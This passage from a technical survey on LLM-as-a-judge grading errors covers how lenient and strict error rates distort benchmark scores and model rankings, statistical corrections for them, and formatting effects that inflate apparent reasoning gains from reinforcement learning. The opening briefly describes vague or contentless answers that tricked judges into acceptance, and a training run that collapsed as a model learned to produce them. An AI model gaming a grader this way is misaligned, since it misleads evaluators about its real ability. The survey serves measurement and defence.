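Khatore and colleagues also conclude that yes-or-no verdicts are harder to manipulate than scores between 0 and 1. On GPQA Diamond, vague answers turned a rejection into an acceptance on at most 9% of questions, while they raised the graded score on 13% to 49%. But any increase in the graded score counted as a success, even a tenth of a point, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

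Gemma-2-2B sometimes accepted every answer in a group of GPQA questions, which are too hard for all the answers to be correct. The other judges' resistance is encouraging, but Khatore and colleagues used the same instructions for every question and did not try to adapt them to a particular judge.

### How much a passed probe proves

If a grader rejects a blank response to all 300 questions in a test, the tester can be about 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 1% of blank responses to similar questions. This bound does not apply to a different response, dataset or prompt. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that another team had retrained to reject known responses with no content. When that team searched for new ones, the retrained judges accepted them 9% to 31% of the time.

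When a judge fails a probe, the lenient rate measured applies only to responses of that kind. If one response in a thousand has no content, a judge that accepts two-thirds of them adds less than 0.1 points to a benchmark score. The danger is greater in training, where a model can learn to produce such responses more often. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed.

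### Older judges and the models of 2026

Most of the judges in these tests date from 2024 or 2025, so their failure rates can't be assumed to hold for current models. In *Judging Against the Reference*, GPT-5 scored at least 95% on every replaced-reference test with reported results for it, including those where GPT-4o did badly. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B also did much better than the ordinary version. Contentless responses are a separate problem, and o1, a reasoning model, accepted many of them on GSM8K. Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey gives acceptance rates for contentless responses for only two commercial judges, GPT-4o and o1, so it offers no direct evidence about their successors.

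Newer judges have been tested broadly, at least on ordinary answers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, grade 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. Each judge saw the reference answer and was run with six combinations of prompt and reasoning effort. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%.

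The direction of the errors varied far more. On 124 answers where at least 90% but not all of the verdicts agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 was strict and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was lenient. Longer prompts made most judges stricter. Across all the answers, 81% of errors were lenient with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. A tester should therefore run probes with the exact model and prompt that will be used for grading.

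This study could not have found a weakness that all ten models share. For 553 of the 600 answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the judges' consensus as the correct label, so if every judge had wrongly accepted an answer, all of their verdicts would have counted as right. A blank response avoids this problem because its correct verdict does not depend on the judges.

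## How lenient and strict errors change benchmark scores

A benchmark score includes the wrong answers the grader accepted and leaves out the correct ones it rejected. The gap between the score and the model's true accuracy depends on the two error rates and on how often the model is right.

### The score formula

The accepted answers are the correct ones that the grader did not reject plus the wrong ones that it missed:

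observed score = true accuracy × (1 − strict rate) + (1 − true accuracy) × lenient rate

The main example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a judge with a lenient rate of 0.3 and a strict rate of 0.1. The table applies the formula to three models graded by that judge.

| True accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Observed score |
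|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.150 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.810 | 0.030 | 0.84 |

The same judge overstates the weakest model's accuracy, gets the middle one's right and understates the strongest one's. The two kinds of error cancel when a model's accuracy equals lenient rate / (lenient rate + strict rate), which is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 here. For the fire-safety judge described earlier, they cancel at about 18%. That judge understated the accuracy of GPT-4o, which was right 72% of the time, but with the same error rates it would slightly overstate that of a model that was right 10% of the time. A score that matches human grading is therefore weak evidence that a grader is accurate, because the errors may cancel at that model's accuracy.

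The formula can also be written as lenient rate + J × true accuracy. The judge in the table has a J of 0.6, so the true gap of 0.40 between the weakest and strongest models shrinks to 0.24. With equal rates for every model, the gaps all shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. (J has a similar role in reinforcement learning, where it scales the training signal.)

The measured gap between two models depends on the judge's J on the questions where the models differ. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) derives this for a judge whose errors depend only on the question and on whether the answer is correct. Accurately grading easy questions that both models get right does not help separate them. If J is 0.9 over a whole benchmark but 0.6 on the questions that only one model gets right, a true gap of 5 points will look like 3. This is a realistic worry, since Huang and colleagues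 suspect that harder problems have answers that are harder to match.

### Hard benchmarks and nearly solved ones

Lenient errors distort scores most on hard benchmarks and strict errors on nearly solved ones, because the lenient error rate applies only to wrong answers and the strict error rate only to correct ones.

| True accuracy | Score with a 5% lenient rate only | Score with a 5% strict rate only |
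|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.9% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 98% | 98.1% | 93.1% |

If a model answers 2% of the questions correctly, a grader with a 5% lenient rate more than triples its score, to 6.9%, and most of the answers the grader accepts are wrong. Lenient errors also make improvements look smaller. If a new model answers 4% correctly, twice as many as the old one, the score rises only to 8.8%. With this grader, the expected score is at least 5%, even for a model that gets every question wrong.

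At 98% accuracy, the same lenient rate adds 0.1 points, while a 5% strict rate subtracts 4.9. With the strict errors alone, the model appears to fail 6.9% of the questions when it fails 2%. A perfect model would score 95%, so a benchmark may seem to leave room for improvement after models have solved it.

### How unequal error rates reverse a ranking

Rankings can change when a grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and model B 76%, and the grader makes no lenient errors. It rejects 10% of A's correct answers, perhaps because A formats them unusually, but only 2% of B's. A scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 72.0% and B scores 0.76 × 0.98 = 74.5%, so B leads by 2.5 points even though A is actually 4 points more accurate. A similar problem lowered the DeepSeek models' scores on Hugging Face's old leaderboard.

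In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) gives a simple way to calculate how grading errors change the gap between two models' scores. Each model's score is off by its lenient errors minus its strict errors, both as shares of all its answers. The error in the gap is the difference between the two models' score errors. A's score is 8.0 points too low and B's is 1.5 points too low, so the grader moves the gap by 6.5 points in B's favour. With B's strict rate fixed at 2%, B overcomes A's four-point lead once A's strict rate passes 6.9%, about five points above B's.

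Comparisons between systems with close scores are the least reliable, because a small difference in error rates can outweigh a small difference in accuracy. Li describes a judge of customer-service agents that penalised a procedural habit the benchmark's own scoring ignored, and so reversed a true nine-point gap.

Li's analysis also shows that a grader can reverse the ranking of two models without favouring either. Suppose a new model gains 10 questions out of 100 that the old one got wrong and loses 6 that the old one got right, for a true improvement of 4 points. If J is 0.5 on the gained questions and 0.9 on the lost ones, the expected change in score is 10 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.9 = −0.4 points. The expected score falls even though the grader treats both models the same on every question, because the answers to the gained questions are harder to grade.

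An overall accuracy figure can hide unequal error rates. Crayton tested an LLM-assisted program that flagged responses making unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The task differs from answer-equivalence grading, but the statistics are the same. Across 288 responses, the program's F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916. Yet it wrongly flagged 7 of 21 acceptable responses under one prompt and 1 of 38 under another. Those groups are too small to establish that the underlying rates differ, and another LLM supplied the reference labels.

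Crayton provided clearer evidence from a larger sample, comparing two prompts on the same 300 combinations of model and question. The difference in unsupported claims was 9.3 points when measured by the program but 2.3 points when measured with the reference labels, and the margin of error for the 2.3-point difference included zero.

### Is leniency the better bias for ranking?

*BLUEX v2* gives no argument for preferring a lenient judge when ranking models, and J does not favour either kind of error. Unequal error rates and random noise give some reason to prefer a lenient judge, but only on benchmarks where models are usually right.

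If the grader makes only lenient errors and accepts 2% of the wrong answers from model A, whose true accuracy is 80%, it would have to accept more than 18% of those from model B, whose true accuracy is 76%, before B took the lead. With strict errors, rejecting just over 6.9% of A's correct answers and 2% of B's was enough. The models give few wrong answers, so even a large difference in lenient rates has little effect. Random lenient errors also add less noise than random strict errors at the same rate. At 80% accuracy, a 10% lenient rate produces 2 errors per 100 answers, while a 10% strict rate produces 8.

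On a hard benchmark, by contrast, lenient errors can reverse a ranking more easily than strict errors can. If the two models are right 24% and 20% of the time, the ranking reverses when the lenient rate is 2% on the stronger model's answers and just over 6.9% on the weaker model's. With strict errors alone, and a rate of 2% on the weaker model's answers, the rate on the stronger model's answers would have to be above 18%.

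The comparison also assumes that the lenient and strict error rates are equal. If two graders instead agree with people equally often, they make the same total number of errors, and leniency loses its advantage. At 80% accuracy, 4 errors per 100 answers means either a lenient rate of 20% (4 of the 20 wrong answers) or a strict rate of 5% (4 of the 80 correct answers). The lenient grader would shrink a 4-point gap between models to 3.2 points, and the strict one would shrink it to 3.8.

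The average score in *BLUEX v2* is 7.93 out of 10, so the preference is defensible there, but it would be a bad choice for a benchmark on which most models fail.

It is also unclear whether the *BLUEX v2* judge was lenient at all. The validation covered 200 grading criteria, and the published agreement rates and kappas are enough to work out how often each grader marked a criterion as met. Two sets of figures fit:

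| | Human reviewer 1 | Human reviewer 2 | Judge | The judge's lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most criteria met | 83.5% | 79% | 74% | Strict |
| Few criteria met | 16.5% | 21% | 26% | Lenient |

The paper describes the judge as lenient, which is true only if the bottom row is correct. However, the top row is much closer to the benchmark's average score. Either the validation sample was unusually hard for the models, or the paper is wrong about the direction of the judge's errors.

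### Correcting a score with the Rogan-Gladen estimator

If the two error rates are known, an evaluator can run the score formula backwards:

corrected score = (observed score − lenient rate) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the earlier example, the observed 0.60 becomes (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.50, and 0.84 becomes 0.54 / 0.6 = 0.90. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the judge does better than random guessing. If the judge guesses randomly, J is zero and the formula divides by zero.

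In practice, evaluators have to estimate the rates from a labelled sample, and the corrected score inherits the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it is the corrected score plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × l(1 − l)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed score on n answers, θ is the corrected score, and l and s are the lenient and strict error rates. The labelled sample contains m₀ wrong answers and m₁ correct ones. Dividing by J² makes the correction very uncertain when the judge is weak.

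Suppose the judge accepts 60% of 1,000 answers, and a labelled sample of 100 wrong and 100 correct answers gives a lenient rate of 0.3 and a strict rate of 0.1. The corrected 95% interval for true accuracy runs from about 0.39 to 0.60. An evaluator who ignored grading errors would report 0.57 to 0.63, which is much narrower but excludes the true value of 0.50. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with this judge, intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy except near the crossover, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

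### How many labels a correction needs

Grading more answers with the judge soon stops narrowing the margin of error. In the example above, grading an unlimited number of answers would reduce it only from about 10 points to 9, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 640 labels.

Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide when this judge's raw score is 0.30. That appears too low. Their formula gives a width of about 0.13 with 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, and getting below 0.1 takes roughly 200 of each. This case is also unusually favourable because a raw score of 0.30 corrects to zero, and the method cuts off the half of the interval below zero.

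The mix of labeled answers matters as well as their number. Lee and colleagues recommend first labeling about 10 wrong and 10 correct answers to get rough estimates of both error rates, then using those estimates to divide the remaining labels. The ratio of wrong to correct answers should be about (1/p − 1) × √(lenient rate / strict rate), where p is the observed score. With the example's observed score of 0.84, this is about one wrong answer for every three correct ones. A strong model has few wrong answers, so grading errors on them hardly affect its score.

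Finding a model's wrong answers can take a lot of work, because nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone has labelled them. If a model is right 98% of the time, finding 50 wrong answers in a random sample takes about 2,500 labels. Labelling only the answers the judge rejected would be faster, but it would miss every lenient error.

Very small samples can produce impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an LLM judge to match recommended titles to a catalogue. On a film dataset, the paper estimated specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

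A correction is worthwhile only if it gives a smaller margin of error than the human labels alone. With 200 labels on randomly chosen answers and no judge, the margin at 50% accuracy is about 7 points, compared with 10 in the example. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which a judge helps. If its lenient and strict error rates are equal, both must be below about 15%, and even then it helps only for accuracies in a range centred on 50%.

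On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, none of the seven judges tested met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark. Judges that see a reference answer have an easier task and should do better. At the error rates reported earlier, using the fire-safety judge would be equivalent to having about a third more human labels, and using GPT-4o to grade algebra would be equivalent to having roughly twice as many. Both figures assume an unlimited supply of judge-graded answers.

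### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference estimates the judge's average error directly, without separating lenient from strict errors:

corrected score = judge's score on the unlabelled answers − (judge's score on the labelled answers − people's score on the labelled answers)

Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers and mark 100 correct, while the judge accepts 120. The judge's score on this sample is 0.10 too high, so an evaluator subtracts 0.10 from the judge's score of 0.60 on the other answers and gets 0.50. A variant of this correction called PPI++ starts from the human score on the labelled answers and uses the judge's grades to adjust it. The weight on that adjustment depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is useless, the weight is near zero and the result stays close to the human score.

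Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the variances of these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The table uses their formulas to show the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a model that is right half the time. It assumes 200 randomly chosen labelled answers and another 1,000 that only the judge has graded.

| Method | Lenient rate 30%, strict rate 10% | Both rates 5% |
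|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±10.3 | ±4.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.8 | ±4.4 |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 | ±4.0 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ is at least as precise as either. With any method, though, a poor judge limits the gain in precision. As Li reports, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt showed in 2025 that the limit depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With the weaker judge in the table, 200 human labels can give at most the precision of 320, and with the better judge, about 1,050.

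Chen and colleagues' own data show that a weak judge contributes little. They estimated win rates between pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, using 41 to 49 human labels per pair and judges with a J of 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. With the human labels alone, they would have been about 0.25 wide.

Prediction-powered inference also needs labelled answers that are representative of the answers being scored. If the labelled answers come from a model that is right 75% of the time, the first judge's lenient and strict errors cancel, so the average error is zero and the correction leaves the weaker model's score at 0.60. Rogan-Gladen would still give 0.50, because it needs only the error rates to be the same for both models. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. It also seems to greatly reduce the labelling required,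 since an evaluator could label one model's answers and use the resulting error rates for every later model.

### Sharing one labelled sample between models

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested that shortcut on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The answer key provided the true scores. Fiedler then estimated the judges' error rates from Qwen's answers alone and used them to correct both models' scores.

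The biology results for Mistral Large are below. The PPI++ estimates use labels from both models.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Judge's lenient rate | 65% | 61% | |
| Judge's strict rate | 25% | 1% | |
| Raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33 points |
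| PPI++ | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 points |

The raw scores already put the models in the wrong order, because the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the mistake much larger. The 95% interval for the corrected gap ran from −49 to −19 points, so the wrong conclusion would have looked certain. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the raw gap was −11.5 points and the corrected gap was −21.8.

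A shared correction subtracts the same lenient rate from both scores and divides both by the same J, so it widens the gap between them but can never change which model is ahead. With the J of 0.38 from Qwen's answers, a gap of −12.7 becomes about −33.

Using separate error rates for each model did not solve the problem either. The Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, because the judge's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

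Checking whether J differs between the models would have caught the biology problem but not a similar one in mathematics. There, Gemma was truly ahead by only 0.3 points. Mistral Large's raw scores put it 4.6 points behind, and the shared correction put it 8.9 behind. The 95% interval for the difference in J included zero, so the check gave no clear warning.

Fiedler's judges saw the question and the model's reasoning with the final letter removed, but no reference answer. They had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. This meant solving the questions themselves, which explains much of their poor performance. Some of the strict errors may also be correct answers with flawed reasoning, which the judges were told to reject. The size of the failure is therefore weak evidence about graders that compare an answer with a reference.

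The mechanism also affects those graders, but less severely. Li shows that correcting one model's score with another model's error rates removes the shrinkage caused by J but divides the error from unequal rates by J. With a J of 0.8, that error grows by a quarter, whereas in Fiedler's biology test it grew by a factor of 2.6. Even with a high J, this correction does not fix a reversed ranking. If an evaluator uses B's strict rate of 2% to correct the scores of both models in the earlier example, A gets 73.5% and B gets 76.0%, although A's true accuracy is 80%.

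Li tested applying the same judge error rates to successive versions of coding agents. LLM judges assessed the agents' code patches, and test results provided the true outcomes. Correcting the new version's score with the judges' error rates on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges also accepted a larger share of failed patches from more capable agents. Wrong answers from a better model may be harder to spot, in which case an old labelled sample would become less reliable with each new model. Nobody has shown the same trend for short answers graded against a reference.

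### The cost of labelling every model

Labelling each model's answers separately avoids the false assumption that the grader's error rates are the same for every model, but it adds noise. Lee and colleagues measured how often corrected and uncorrected scores put six models in the same order as human votes on Chatbot Arena. They used 10% of the human-labelled data for the correction and repeated the test with 100 random splits.

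| Judge | Correct order, raw scores | Correct order, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |

The correction made the ranking more accurate when the raw ranking was usually wrong, but less accurate when it was usually right. When the researchers used 40% of the data to correct GPT-4.1's scores, the corrected order was right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the raw scores on the remaining data.

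Evaluators can test whether a grader treats models differently before deciding how to correct its scores. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends fitting a regression to scores from both people and the grader, with a term for each combination of grader and model. A clear effect for one combination means that the grader favours or penalises that model relative to people. The paper demonstrates this on simulated data. For yes-or-no verdicts, the term would show only the net effect of lenient and strict errors, so a grader that makes more of both on one model could appear to treat it fairly.

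These tests need many labels too. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between error rates of around 20% to 30% takes about 292 labelled responses of the relevant kind in each group. For lenient errors, these are wrong answers from each model. An evaluator who can collect that many labels may do better to compare the human verdicts directly. In Li's coding test, the true outcomes came from running the software's tests. Adding the judge's verdicts to the outcomes of 80 tasks narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions by only 5%, because the versions mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

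## When the choice of grader changes a claim about what models can do

On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the choice of judge has changed which model ranks first. Grading errors have also made reinforcement learning seem to greatly improve reasoning when most of the gain was in formatting. They have also led researchers to choose worse confidence estimates over better ones.

### A different leader on Omni-MATH

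For *Omni-MATH*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) trained a judge, Omni-Judge, on about 17,600 verdicts by GPT-4o. Omni-Judge agreed with people on 86% of answers, while GPT-4o agreed with them on 98%. The gaps between the models of 2024 were so wide on these problems that a judge could make many mistakes without changing their order. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 60.5%, o1-preview scored 52.6%, and the best model outside OpenAI's o1 series scored about 36%.

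By January 2026, the best models were much closer together. Ballon and colleagues had five of them answer the 4,181 problems in their cleaned set, then graded every answer with both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini. The last three columns below give Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's, in percentage points.

| Model | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini | Difference, all problems | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |
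|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | −6.5 | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | +0.1 | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | −1.1 | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | −5.5 | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | −4.4 | −2.5 | −6.7 |

Kimi leads Gemini by 3.6 points under Omni-Judge but trails it by 3.1 points under GPT-5 mini. The two models' 95% intervals don't overlap under either judge, so an evaluator who used only one judge would have reported a clear winner. The judges disagree much more on the hardest quarter of the problems, where switching from GPT-5 mini to Omni-Judge moves the gap by about 16 points.

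The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. The mathematicians audited 100 of these, and Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases without dataset errors. Usually it had misjudged whether two answers were equivalent, sometimes in very simple cases. For example, one reference answer gives the height of a cone as 1/2 + √93/6. GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number over a common denominator, and Omni-Judge rejected it.

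GPT-5's two scores differ by only 1.1 points, or about 44 answers, which hides most of these errors. The graders disagreed on 338 answers, so the disagreements must have run in both directions. Omni-Judge rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. If GPT-5 mini's verdicts are treated as correct, Omni-Judge rejected about 5% of GPT-5's correct answers (the strict rate) and accepted about 23% of its incorrect ones (the lenient rate). At those rates, the two kinds of error cancel out for a model that is right 81% of the time, which is close to GPT-5's accuracy.

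The same rates would have given Gemini a score of about 87%, well above the 83.4% it received. If Omni-Judge was equally lenient with both models, it must have rejected about 10% of Gemini's correct answers, twice its rate for GPT-5, for reasons nobody has established. The mathematicians checked only GPT-5's answers, so the evidence that Gemini really led is indirect. GPT-5 mini was by far the better judge of GPT-5's answers and probably of the other models' too. Favouritism is unlikely to explain its ranking, because it placed two other companies' models above GPT-5.

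The choice of judge also affects how close the benchmark appears to being solved. Gemini fails one problem in six when Omni-Judge grades its answers and one in ten when GPT-5 mini does. Ballon and colleagues conclude that where scores stop rising depends on the dataset, the model and the judge together.

### Why the order of models often survives

Changing the judge does not always change the ranking. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 52 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam and repeated the test with several judges. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first with every judge, scoring between 59.6% and 69.2%. DeepSeek v3.2 scored between 34.6% and 48.1%, and Kimi K2 between 32.7% and 38.5%.

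Gemini's worst result was still more than 11 points above the best result of either rival, so only very unequal error rates could have moved it out of first place. Kimi and Gemini were about 3 points apart on Omni-MATH. The ranges for DeepSeek and Kimi overlap in the newer test, so the order of those two is less certain. Models in that test could also ask the judge yes-or-no questions about their intermediate steps before answering, so some of the variation in scores may come from better or worse hints. With 52 problems, each one is worth almost 2 points.

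Chandak and colleagues found that changing the form of the question affected model rankings much more than changing the grader. DeepSeek-V3, Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-4B produced nearly the same ranking when they graded free-form answers against references, but that ranking differed substantially from the multiple-choice one. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3 27B and a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 fell considerably when they had to answer without options, while several small commercial models, including GPT-4o mini, rose.

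The same change made GPQA-Diamond look further from solved. Scores fell by more than 20% without the options, and the best model tested scored about 60%. The drop came mostly from the change in task, since a model that can pick the right option by elimination may be unable to produce the answer unaided. It is weak evidence about whether the multiple-choice grader made errors, but it shows that a GPQA-Diamond score can refer to two quite different abilities, choosing an answer and producing one.

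### Formatting that looks like better reasoning

A claim that training has improved a model's reasoning compares the same model before and after training. Strict errors can distort this comparison badly, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for writing answers that the checker can read. Suppose training raises a model's true accuracy from 60% to 62%. Before training, the checker rejects 25% of its correct answers because of their format, and afterwards it rejects only 2%. With no lenient errors, the scores are:

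- before training: 0.60 × 0.75 = 45.0%
- after training: 0.62 × 0.98 = 60.8%

The measured gain is 15.8 points, and the real one is 2.

In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured real cases of this on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems. The prompt told models to write the final answer after four hash marks. A strict checker read only the first number after the marks. A second checker did the same but used the last number in the response if it found nothing there. The researchers also graded the same responses with Math-Verify.

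| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain | Gain with fallback | Gain with Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | +64.3 | +4.6 | +3.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | +31.3 | +5.2 | +4.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | +19.8 | +4.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | +13.9 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The gain under the strict checker equals the gain under the fallback checker plus the fall in the share of answers that only the fallback checker marks correct. For the smallest Qwen model, that fall accounts for 59.7 of the 64.3 points. This is arithmetic and doesn't prove what caused the change. The fallback checker can also make lenient errors, since the last number in a response isn't always the model's answer. But people checked the answers in three settings, and in each the strict score rose by more than the share of correct answers did.

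A small change to the prompt produced much of the same gain without training. When Chang and colleagues reworded the instruction, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's score under the strict checker rose from 11.1% to 54.4%. The trained model scored 74.5% with the new wording, almost the same as before. With the new prompt, the measured improvement from training is therefore 20 points instead of 64.

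Chang and colleagues' main experiment suggests that the models had learned something narrower than the general skill of following a format, which arguably deserves credit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to put its answers in a box, then asked for hash marks. Before training, about 95% of its responses contained an answer after the marks. Training reduced that share by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and raised it by 2.5 points in the fifth. In those four runs, a strict checker looking for hash marks would have shown a large loss of mathematical ability, while one looking for boxes could have shown a gain.

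Format can also distort comparisons between training methods. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a combination of three rewards scored 58.5% on GSM8K, while a model trained with a larger combination scored 66.0%. The checker required a particular tag around the answer. When it could also find numbers elsewhere in the response, the models scored 67.7% and 67.3% respectively, so most of the original gap came from missing tags rather than worse reasoning.

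### Regrading released models

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) looked for this effect in models that developers had already released. Lyu gave general multiple-choice questions to pairs of models, each pair consisting of a base model and a version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Developers often present gains on such questions as evidence that reasoning skills carry over to other subjects. The models wrote free text, so a checker still had to find the chosen letter in each response.

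For one question about a runner's speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained version ended with B in a box. Both are right, but a checker that reads only boxes credits just the second. Lyu ran several checkers on the two models' answers to 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test:

| Checker | Where it looks for the answer | Gain from training |
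|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | Last box | +30.6 points |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box | +30.6 points |
| Lyu's own | Box or a stated answer in the text | +9.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Box, then letters in the text | +1.0 point |
| simple-evals | A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

The same responses therefore support a claim of a very large improvement, a small one or a slight decline. Lyu's checker still overstates the gain here because the base model often wrote its chosen option on a line by itself, where the checker didn't search.

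Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public checkers and 4.0 with Lyu's, so about 82% of the apparent gain came from formatting. The figure was 77% when language models graded a sample of the responses instead, and 79% even when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

The result does not extend to every model. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another method, whose base model already used boxes when asked, the formatting share was about 2%, with a 95% interval from −19% to 20%. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some checkers to benchmarks their developers had not used them on, so readers cannot subtract the 82% from any published result. In a pilot test with another prompt, the share for one pair and benchmark was 31%, compared with 86% to 88% with the two main prompts.

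Lyu summarises a 2025 essay by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who examined seven papers that reported gains from reinforcement learning. Most of these papers reported a lower score for the base model than its official score, partly because of answer format and parsing. A baseline that is 10 points too low adds 10 points to the reported gain, even if the trained model's score is correct.

Some researchers have adjusted their comparisons for formatting errors. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares a base model with a version trained on a collection of puzzles. The base model often missed the format that the checker expected, so the researchers clarified the prompt and widened the checker's search before comparing the two.

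*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes a different control, in which the researchers trained a second model with rewards for format alone. Their method, which rewards a model for confidence, generally beat that control, though it sometimes did about as well or slightly worse. This comparison shows whether a method teaches more than formatting, but it requires another training run, which takes much more compute than regrading stored responses.

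### Gains that graders agree on, and gains they hide

When a model improves greatly at mathematics, the choice of grader can make little difference to the measured gain. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and graded the results with three rule-based checkers and two LLM judges. The measured gains were 28 to 33 points under all five graders, and for any one trained model the graders differed by at most 1.1 points.

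However, the test was less sensitive to formatting than most because each model made 32 attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if the grader accepted any of them. A model that misses the required format half the time will still use it in some of its attempts.

The untrained model's scores are also surprisingly low, between 61% and 65%. GSM8K supplied 1,319 of Fetanat's 1,819 problems, and Chang and colleagues' figures imply that the same model answers about 92% of GSM8K correctly in a single attempt when the checker is flexible. That would give it 67% on Fetanat's set even if it solved none of the harder problems. Something that affected all five graders, such as responses cut off early, may have lowered the untrained model's scores, and comparing the graders with one another would not reveal it.

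Lenient errors can hide a gain by leaving little room for one. Fetanat's two LLM judges also graded computer programs and gave the untrained model more than 95%, so training could not have raised its score by more than 5 points. The judges were probably too lenient, since in a separate comparison on one of the two programming benchmarks, the stronger judge scored models 5 to 9 points higher than running the programs did. The measured gains ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points. For two training runs that differed only in random seed, the weaker judge showed gains of 0.5 and 1.4 points, while the stronger judge showed 0.7 for both. Fetanat declines to conclude that training improved the model's programming.

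### Choosing between confidence estimates

Grading errors also affect claims about how well a model can estimate whether its answers are correct. A model can state a probability that its answer is correct, which a developer can use to decide when the system should answer or abstain. These probabilities are often badly calibrated, so developers also try adjusted versions, fitted to answers that a grader has marked right or wrong. They usually keep the version with the lowest Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the grader's verdict (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect).

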